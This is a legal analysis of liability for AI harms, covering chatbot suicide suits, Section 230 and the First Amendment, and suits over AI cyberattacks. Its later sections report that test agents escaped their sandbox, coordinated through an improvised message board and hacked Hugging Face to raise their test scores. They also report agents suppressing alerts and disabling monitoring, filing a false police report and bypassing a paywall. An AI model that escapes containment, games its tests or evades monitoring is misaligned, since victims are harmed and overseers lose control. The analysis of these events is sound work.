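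| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | California Superior Court, 3 February 2026 | Request for coordination | Twelve suits proceed together |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Federal court, Northern District of California, 13 April 2026 | Motion to dismiss or pause | The suit need not wait for a related state case |
| Anonymous woman's suit over an alleged stalker | California Superior Court, San Francisco, 13 April 2026 | Emergency hearing | OpenAI must keep the man's account suspended until 6 May |

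*Lyons* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that his estate says ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, while a separate state suit alleges it contributed to his mother's killing. The estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, lists the April ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but easy to misread, because OpenAI had asked the judge only to defer to the state court. In the stalking case, reported in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), the judge kept the account blocked to prevent possible harm while the suit continued, and did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

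A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their social media platforms as a child, and the judge let the $6 million verdict stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The case shows that jurors will blame a platform for harm to a user's mental health, though the award is small for either company.

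State governments have mostly avoided the question of whether an AI model is a product. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. A state can win on that theory without showing that ChatGPT is a product. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on the same day as the eight states.

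### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its maker's own design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care. Copies of a model are normally identical, so this kind of defect should be rare. A plaintiff might still argue that a model departs from its intended design when it breaks its developer's published rules. The developer would answer that training made every copy behave this way, so any defect is in the design. The distinction matters because a plaintiff who proves a manufacturing defect does not have to propose a better design.

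A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. A plaintiff who already knew of the risk, or who never read the warnings, usually cannot show that a better warning would have helped. Warnings also don't protect a bystander who never uses the model.

Most AI suits will probably depend on whether the design was defective, which states judge by two main tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court endorsed this test in an asbestos case in 2015. Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares a design's dangers with its benefits. The Restatement (Third) requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced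 the danger, and to show that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

California, where the coordinated suits are, accepts either test. Under California's risk-utility test, if a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California courts use the consumer-expectation test only when people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Most parents would expect a chatbot not to encourage a child's suicide. Few people know how reliable a misuse filter should be, so a jury would need expert testimony and would apply the risk-utility test.

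### A safer design on trial

Suppose a developer left an available safeguard out of a chatbot, that the safeguard would block 90% of harmful requests but also refuse 2% of legitimate ones, and that 100 of every million requests are harmful. These numbers are invented, but a real trial would need numbers of the same kind.

| Per million requests | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
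| Harmful requests answered | 100 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 0 | 19,998 |

The safeguard blocks about 222 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. A jury would weigh that ratio, which seems to favor the developer, together with the cost of each mistake. If one harmful answer in a thousand leads to a $1 million injury, the average harmful answer costs $1,000, and blocking 90 of them saves $90,000. If a wrongly refused user loses ten cents' worth of time rewording the question, the refusals cost about $2,000, and the developer should have used the safeguard. If the users are nurses or engineers who lose $10 each time, the refusals cost about $200,000, and the developer has the better argument. The savings equal the cost of the refusals at about $4.50 per refusal.

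The result also depends on who uses the chatbot. If 1,000 requests in a million were harmful, the safeguard would prevent $900,000 of harm and still refuse almost the same number of legitimate requests. A plaintiff might therefore do better to propose the safeguard only for teenagers' accounts, or only for conversations that show signs of distress.

The plaintiff's lawyers would look for the developer's test results and for messages in which staff discussed leaving the safeguard out. If a rival's chatbot already used the safeguard, that would help show it was practical. The Raines make a similar argument. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the technology OpenAI already used to block requests for copyrighted material could also block conversations about self-harm. OpenAI could reply that song lyrics are easier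 to recognize than despair, which can be mistaken for fiction or a dark joke.

The developer would bring records of the people the safeguard refused. Some might be crisis counselors or worried friends asking how to help, and refusing them could itself do harm. An expert might testify that other protections already stopped most of the danger, so the safeguard would have added less protection than the 90% figure implies.

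The plaintiff must also show that the safeguard would have made a difference in this case. A safeguard that works 90% of the time on average might still have missed the messages at issue, but an expert can test it on the actual conversation. Repeated attempts can help either side's argument. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tries five times has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). But if the safeguard ends the conversation or alerts someone the first time it detects a problem, it would miss all of five troubling messages in only 1 in 100,000 conversations. Both figures overstate the effect of repetition, because real attempts are not independent. A message that gets past a filter once will probably get past it again.

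OpenAI added parental controls after the Raines sued. Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use such later changes to prove that the earlier design was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix problems. California's courts allow that evidence in strict liability claims, so the Raines could use the new controls in those claims to argue that a safer design was possible.

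### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects YouTube from most suits over what its users say in their videos. But a company is responsible for information it helps to create, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. A developer would have the strongest case for protection when its model only quotes or links to someone else's web page. The argument that every answer comes from other people's writing, because the model learned from it, is much weaker, since an author also learns from other people's books.

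Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. Sharkey recounts that in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, Google's lawyer Lisa Blatt told the Supreme Court in 2023 that product liability claims worried her more than defamation claims. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from the state's claims about addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). Stan writes that courts have also rejected a Section 230 defense for chatbots. Character.AI mainly relied on other arguments in *Garcia*, including the First Amendment.

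Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. She drew on a 2024 social media case in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. Conway was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", so the defendants could raise the argument again with more evidence.

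FIRE criticizes this analysis as cursory and notes that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. Courts have dismissed suits that blamed video games and films for killings. Users also have a real interest in what a chatbot tells them, regardless of who or what wrote it. But the First Amendment does not protect all harmful speech. In 1997 a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded for the sake of argument that it meant to help murderers, however, and an AI developer is unlikely to concede that.

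A suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University may test the defense again. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

A developer that relies on both the First Amendment and Section 230 also risks undermining one defense with the other. To claim First Amendment protection, it could point to the detailed written principles it uses in training and argue that the model's answers express the company's own choices. But the more the answers are the company's own, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided them, as Section 230 requires.

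### Terms of service and misuse

OpenAI told the court in the Raines' case that their son's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his death, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Bloomberg's Metz that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Companies generally have to design for foreseeable misuse. In many states, a user's share of the blame reduces the damages without ending the case.

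Terms of service give a developer limited protection against claims for physical injury. Courts usually refuse to let a seller disclaim liability for injuries caused by a defective new product. Minors can often cancel their contracts. The terms also do not bind a stranger whom a user harms, because the stranger never agreed to them. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the duty to take reasonable care extends to everyone a company foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract.

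Written warnings helped OpenAI more in *Walters*. Its terms said that ChatGPT makes things up, and it argued that the user who received the false accusation knew it was false, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). A judge let the case proceed in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI the next year, partly because the warnings made it unreasonable to take the answer as fact. What the reader believed is central in a defamation case, but a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes would help a developer much less if its chatbot had encouraged a teenager to harm himself.

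### The developer and the company that deploys the model

Many people use a frontier model through another company's app. If the app harms someone, the developer can say that it supplied only a component and that the company deploying the model chose how to use it. Under the law on components, the developer is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the final product and the integration made that product defective.

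Garcia used the second answer against Google. She alleged that Character.AI's founders had first built the underlying model at Google and that Google later supplied computing power the app could not have existed without. Conway found this enough to let the claim proceed, and she also let Garcia pursue Google for knowingly helping Character.AI distribute a defective product. Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A developer that only sells standard access to its model has a better defense than Google did, since Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to one customer. But if the model behaves dangerously in every app, the developer remains exposed to liability.

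Responsibility is harder to divide when models act for people. In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that a court could divide responsibility for an agent among the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customized the agent and the user. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though the companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share.

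A state's rules for collecting damages can matter as much as how the jury divides blame. Suppose a jury awards $10 million and assigns 70% of the fault to a startup that deployed a model and 30% to the model's developer, and the startup is bankrupt. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the victim collects $3 million. In a state with joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $10 million from the developer, which gives developers a strong reason to supervise their customers.

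### Negligence where there is no product

A court that calls a chatbot a service can still find its developer negligent. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, as well as carelessness and causation. In *Garcia*, the defendants said they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Conway held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty, because the release of Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. OpenAI similarly argues in the Florida State case that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Crimes by users also raise separate problems of causation.

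A plaintiff without a product claim could still sue for negligence, and the safeguard example would look much the same at trial, because the risk-utility test already depends on whether a reasonable company would have chosen a safer design. But the plaintiff would lose the consumer-expectation test and, in California, the rule that makes the company justify its design. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson goes further and argues that general rules like these can handle AI without new statutes, and that such statutes tend to protect established companies.

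In a negligence case, the jury can consider the company's conduct as well as its product. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness. Developers' published frameworks, and the controls six companies promised at the White House in September, could therefore help a jury decide what reasonable care requires. Trump called those promises only morally binding, but a plaintiff could still ask why a company had not kept them.

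Negligence also covers models that a company never sells. Product liability generally requires the defendant to have sold or distributed something, and a developer that uses a model only internally has done neither. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The victims could sue the company for careless testing, but they would have trouble arguing that the model was a defective product. Sacks's reply to Amodei named product liability, which may not cover the Hugging Face incident because it began with agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

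## How courts would treat a cyberattack that a model enabled or carried out

Sacks's warning about product liability applies when a criminal uses a model to break into someone's computers. The developer would then argue that the criminal is to blame. OpenAI could not make that argument about the Hugging Face incident, because its own agents attacked without being told to. But the victim may have no product on which to base a product liability claim.

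### Attacks by criminals and attacks that nobody ordered

Hackers were already using frontier models in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November, the company published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

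The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, began as a test of how well OpenAI's agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep each agent in a sealed environment. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the company had misconfigured a service the agents shared, which let them exchange messages and, on 9 July, reach the internet. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, looking for data that would raise their test scores. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents got into five customer datasets but that Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other data, models or applications.

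Other developers soon found similar problems. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems outside the company. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe incidents involving Meta's and Google's models.

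Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions other conduct by the agents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent getting around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Most of the known harm from these incidents is unauthorized access and copied data, which limits how much money a victim could recover.

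### The lawsuits and investigations of 2026

The legal response has concentrated on the attacks that nobody ordered. None of the actions below seeks damages for a hacked company.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Against | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | 15 state attorneys general | OpenAI | Preservation of evidence |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | OpenAI | An order against unauthorized access to computers |
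| October | Federal Trade Commission | Anthropic and OpenAI | Documents, then testimony from Anthropic executives |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | An order to change their practices |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | A similar order, penalties, restitution and any profits from the violations |

In the August letter, US state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

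LASST's suit against OpenAI appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to CNBC, as cited in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Constantin adds that Hugging Face is not a party. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime statute, but it sues under the state's Unfair Competition Law because the hacked computers were not its own. Under that law, a private plaintiff can win a court order but not damages, and must have lost money or property. LASST says it meets that requirement because it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the plaintiff did not spend the money merely to prepare its lawsuit. OpenAI calls LASST's case "completely without merit".

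California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not need to show a loss of his own to sue. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights the whole community shares. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

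The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million readers, the maximum would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its surgical mesh. Bonta's accusation of deception could therefore cost OpenAI more than a penalty based on the number of incidents.

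The nuisance claim is less certain. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021 because it did not want nuisance law to govern the sale of lawful products. That reasoning has less force here because Bonta objects to OpenAI's own testing, but a judge may doubt that a break-in at one company interfered with the rights of the public. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out his company over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

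The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is still investigating. It is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported the agency's demands on 15 October. Eleven days later, the agency demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

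The FTC has a useful precedent in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which a federal appeals court let it treat a hotel chain's poor computer security as an unfair practice. Hackers had broken in three times, and the court did not accept that their crimes excused the company. But Wyndham had lost its own customers' data, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked a different company. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, so it is more likely to seek an order about future conduct.

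### When a criminal uses the model

If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, causing equipment to fail and patients to be harmed, the patients can sue the developer for negligence even without a contract. However, people generally have no duty to prevent someone else's crime. The developer would argue that it only failed to stop a hacker, while the patients would argue that it gave the hacker a tool and could have refused. Courts find a duty more readily when the defendant's own activity increased the danger, which favors the patients.

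Even a careless developer may escape liability if the hacker's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier actor of legal responsibility. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime also does not excuse a defendant when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A filter against hacking requests exists only to stop hackers, so in a court that follows this rule, a developer that carelessly left the filter out could hardly shift all liability to the hacker.

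Developers' own warnings also make it hard for them to deny that they foresaw the danger. Bonta points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But van der Merwe and colleagues caution that foreseeability is flexible, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

Courts ruled in opposite ways on whether victims of two terrorist attacks could sue manufacturers. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued a fertilizer maker, arguing that it could have sold a version that would not explode. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) because it found the bombers' crime unforeseeable. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a federal judge in New York let victims sue Boeing over cockpit doors that failed to keep hijackers out. A missing AI safeguard is more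 like the cockpit door than the fertilizer, because the door's designers knew that hijackers might try to get through it.

Gun makers have usually won lawsuits over shootings committed with their products. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court reasoned that too many sellers and buyers separated the manufacturers from the shootings, and it worried that liability would have no limit. In 2005, Congress gave the gun industry broad immunity from such suits, but that immunity does not cover AI developers.

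The comparison with guns is weaker when a developer runs the model on its own servers. A gun maker loses control of a gun after shipping it, but this developer receives every request a hacker sends and can refuse the request or close the account. A developer that has published the model's weights can do neither, so *Hamilton* would help it much more.

Suits over stolen data have gone better for plaintiffs. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers had stolen the personal and tax details of 62,000 employees of a medical center. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data and that the hackers' crime did not remove that duty. A federal judge also let banks proceed with a suit against the retailer Target, which they accused of disabling a security feature before hackers stole its customers' card details in 2013. These decisions are good answers to the superseding-cause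 defense, but they are weaker support for a duty, because UPMC and Target held the stolen data and an AI developer may have no connection with a hacker's victim.

Courts have decided fewer cases about insecure software, partly because licenses limit what customers can claim. Jeep owners sued Fiat Chrysler after researchers showed in 2015 that they could take control of a Jeep over the internet. A federal appeals court ruled against the owners in 2022 because they had not shown that the flaw had cost them anything. The hospital's patients would not have that problem. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and a Georgia judge later let Delta Air Lines sue CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass. The ruling supports the idea that software companies must test what they send out, but Delta was a customer and no criminal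 was involved.

None of these cases is similar enough to settle the question, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about AI misuse as they have about guns.

### Proving that the model made the difference

The patients must also prove that their injuries would probably not have happened if the developer had been careful, which means a chance above 50%. Suppose that attacks like this one succeed 30% of the time without the model and 50% of the time with it. If the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, then of every 50 attacks that succeed with the model, 30 would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model made the difference in any one successful attack is therefore 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, and the patients lose. If only 20% of attacks succeed without the model, the chance is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, and they can win.

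In general, the model must more than double the attack's chance of success. A federal appeals court applied the same threshold in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), when it required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

An all-or-nothing standard can make developers pay too little or too much. In the table's hypothetical, each successful attack does $1 million of damage, and every victim sues with only these averages as evidence.

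| Per 100 attacks with the model | 30% succeed without it | 20% succeed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Attacks in which the model made the difference | 20 | 30 |
| Damage the model caused | $20 million | $30 million |
| Damages the developer pays | $0 | $50 million |

Some states let a patient whose doctor missed a cancer recover damages for the lost chance of survival. If courts did the same here, each victim would receive 40% of the loss in the middle column and 60% in the last column. The developer would then pay $20 million or $30 million, respectively, which is exactly the damage its model caused. However, courts have mostly limited this approach to medical cases.

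Evidence about the particular attacker can matter more than averages. A beginner who had never written a working attack might have had almost no chance without the model. A skilled team working for a foreign government might have succeeded without it, though perhaps against fewer targets, even if the model did 80 to 90% of the work. A developer is therefore more exposed to liability when its model helps a beginner.

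The right comparison also depends on what the developer did wrong. If it left out a safeguard, the jury should compare the attack with one that used the same model with the safeguard in place. A safeguard that blocked 90% of these attackers would leave a success rate of 32% in the first example (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50%) and 23% in the second. The chance that the attack succeeded because the safeguard was missing falls to 36% in the first example and 54% in the second. If blocked attackers could switch to an equally good model from another company, the safeguard would hardly have changed the outcome, and the claim would probably fail.

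Victims may not know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. A developer's logs could show what happened on its servers, but a victim has to identify the developer before a court will order it to hand over the logs. A criminal who runs a downloaded model privately may leave no logs at all. California's Supreme Court once let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken hold its manufacturers liable in proportion to their market shares, because the women couldn't tell which company had made the pills. That approach may not work for AI, because the pills were interchangeable, while models differ in their capabilities and in how well their safeguards work.

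### When the developer's own agents attack

In an autonomous attack, no criminal stands between the developer and the victim, so the developer cannot point to a superseding crime. Causation is also simpler to show, because Hugging Face can compare an attack by OpenAI's agents with no attack at all and does not need to estimate how well a hacker would have done without the model.

A California law in effect since January 2026 bars developers, including OpenAI, from defending themselves by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). The plaintiff still has to prove its case, including carelessness if the claim is negligence. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

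The evidence of carelessness at OpenAI is substantial. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company that the agents were using an improvised message board to move through its network, almost two weeks before they reached the internet. Staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had also run the test without the classifiers that block risky cyber activity. It can reasonably reply that testers must remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. But a company that removes one protection for good reason must strengthen the others, and OpenAI had misconfigured the service meant to contain the agents.

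A victim without such detailed reports could ask the jury to infer carelessness from the event itself. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic example, a barrel of flour fell from an English warehouse window onto a passerby in 1863. The plaintiff must show that such accidents do not normally happen without negligence and that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that a court could likewise infer fault, without examining the software, when a driverless car runs a red light.

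Control is easy to show when the developer runs the test on its own servers. It is harder to show that agents normally escape only when a company is careless. OpenAI has said that every major lab has identified the same challenge, which suggests that even a careful company might lose control. But a court can find a whole industry's practice careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few owners supplied them. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the evaluator METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. A jury might find those precautions inadequate even though they are common.

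Product liability fits an internal test poorly because the developer has not yet put the model on the market. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the Hugging Face attacker as an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", but the agents were supposed to stay in OpenAI's research environment. One of the two models behind the agents was an internal version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A defect in the version OpenAI supplies to customers would not make the internal version a marketed product. The victim has a slightly better argument if the developer sent the model to an outside tester, though a court may decide that the tester received it for inspection rather than use.

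A product liability claim is much easier to bring once the developer has released the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user with no criminal purpose who asks a released model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. The account holders could argue both that the developer was negligent and that its product was defective.

### Agency law and computer-crime statutes

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it told them not to. At a Senate hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm compared AI agents to employees when discussing the Hugging Face attack. He said that if readers replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". Employees who broke into another company to improve their test scores might well be acting in the course of their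 work, because they would be trying to complete the task their employer had given them.

Agency law does not yet hold a developer liable for an AI agent's actions the way it holds an employer liable for an employee's. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. A company is responsible for how it uses a tool, but the victim normally has to show that the company itself did something wrong. No precedent requires a court to extend the employer's rule to AI agents, but a court could do so because the reasons for the rule apply to them too. The developer chooses the task, profits from the work and can supervise it.

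The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly targets people who intend to break into computers. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not look at a charge under the present statute. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that other legal experts thought prosecutors would face an extremely high burden.

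Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. But the act rules out civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and a developer would surely argue that an escaped agent falls under that exclusion. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the act to operators of AI agents, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

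California's statute also requires the defendant to act "knowingly". LASST argues that OpenAI's staff or officers either knew of the access or were willfully blind to it (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness usually means believing a fact is very likely and deliberately avoiding confirming it. The alert of 27 June helps LASST, but staff who examine an alert and make the wrong decision may only be careless.

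Each new incident makes it harder for a developer to claim ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident could say it had not known what its agents might do. Boone notes that in October OpenAI reported finding internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the company ran a similar test next year with the same weaknesses, a prosecutor or a victim would have a better case. Even then, the company could know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that these agents were breaking into a particular computer.

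### Abnormally dangerous activity

A company that stores explosives in a city must pay for the damage if they explode, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this form of strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and whether it is unusual. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, because few companies do it and a model that can carry out cyberattacks may pose unusually large risks. They add that courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities.

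Jack Nelson, a lawyer and the security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Tiger owners are liable even if they lock the cage, under a rule called strict liability. If courts applied the same rule here, Hugging Face would need to prove only that the dangerous activity caused its loss, and it would not matter whether OpenAI had responded sensibly to the June alert.

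The main obstacle to strict liability is that care might have prevented the attack. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railroad sued a chemical company after a toxic liquid leaked from a tank car near Chicago. The federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because carelessness had probably caused the leak, and negligence law was enough to deal with that. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a misconfigured service at OpenAI.

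If OpenAI argues that no known precaution could have contained its agents, it strengthens the case for strict liability, but if it argues that ordinary precautions work, it has to explain why it did not take them. A developer could avoid both problems by showing that it took all the ordinary precautions and that they almost always work. That would be difficult for OpenAI after more than 80 losses of control.

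Under the Restatement (Third), the theory also covers only physical injury and property damage, so it fits an attack that makes a hospital machine fail better than one that copies data. Courts usually do not apply it to a dangerous object that has left its maker's hands, which makes it a better fit for harm from a developer's own tests than for crimes by customers.

### What a hacked company could recover

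The economic loss rule usually prevents a plaintiff from recovering for negligence that caused only financial loss, with no injury or property damage. Judges adopted it partly because one accident can cause financial losses for an enormous number of people. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the businesses could not recover the lost income from the gas company. A botnet that closed online stores for a week would cause the same kind of loss on a far larger scale.

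Suppose an autonomous attack costs a company $10 million. The company spends $500,000 to replace ruined machines and $2.5 million on investigators and overtime, and it loses $7 million in sales. A strict court would let it recover only the $500,000 and any other losses it could trace to the ruined machines. If the attackers only copied data, the company might recover nothing in a negligence suit. Judges disagree about whether erased or corrupted data counts as damaged property, so if the attack destroyed the company's records, recovery would depend on the court.

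The rule against recovering purely financial losses has exceptions. In *Dittman*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue their employer for such losses because its duty to protect their data did not come from a contract. Some courts have rejected banks' claims for the cost of replacing cards after a data breach, while the judge in the Target case let similar claims proceed. A hacked company could argue that it had no chance to protect itself by contract, since it had never dealt with the developer. But the businesses near the gas leak had no contract with the gas company either, and they still could not recover their financial losses.

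The hacked company might instead sue for trespass to its computers, a tort that does not require a contract. California's Supreme Court limited that claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), where a former employee had sent unwanted emails to thousands of Intel workers. The court held that he had not committed a trespass because the emails had not damaged the computers or interfered with how they worked. Agents that quietly copied five datasets might not have committed a trespass either.

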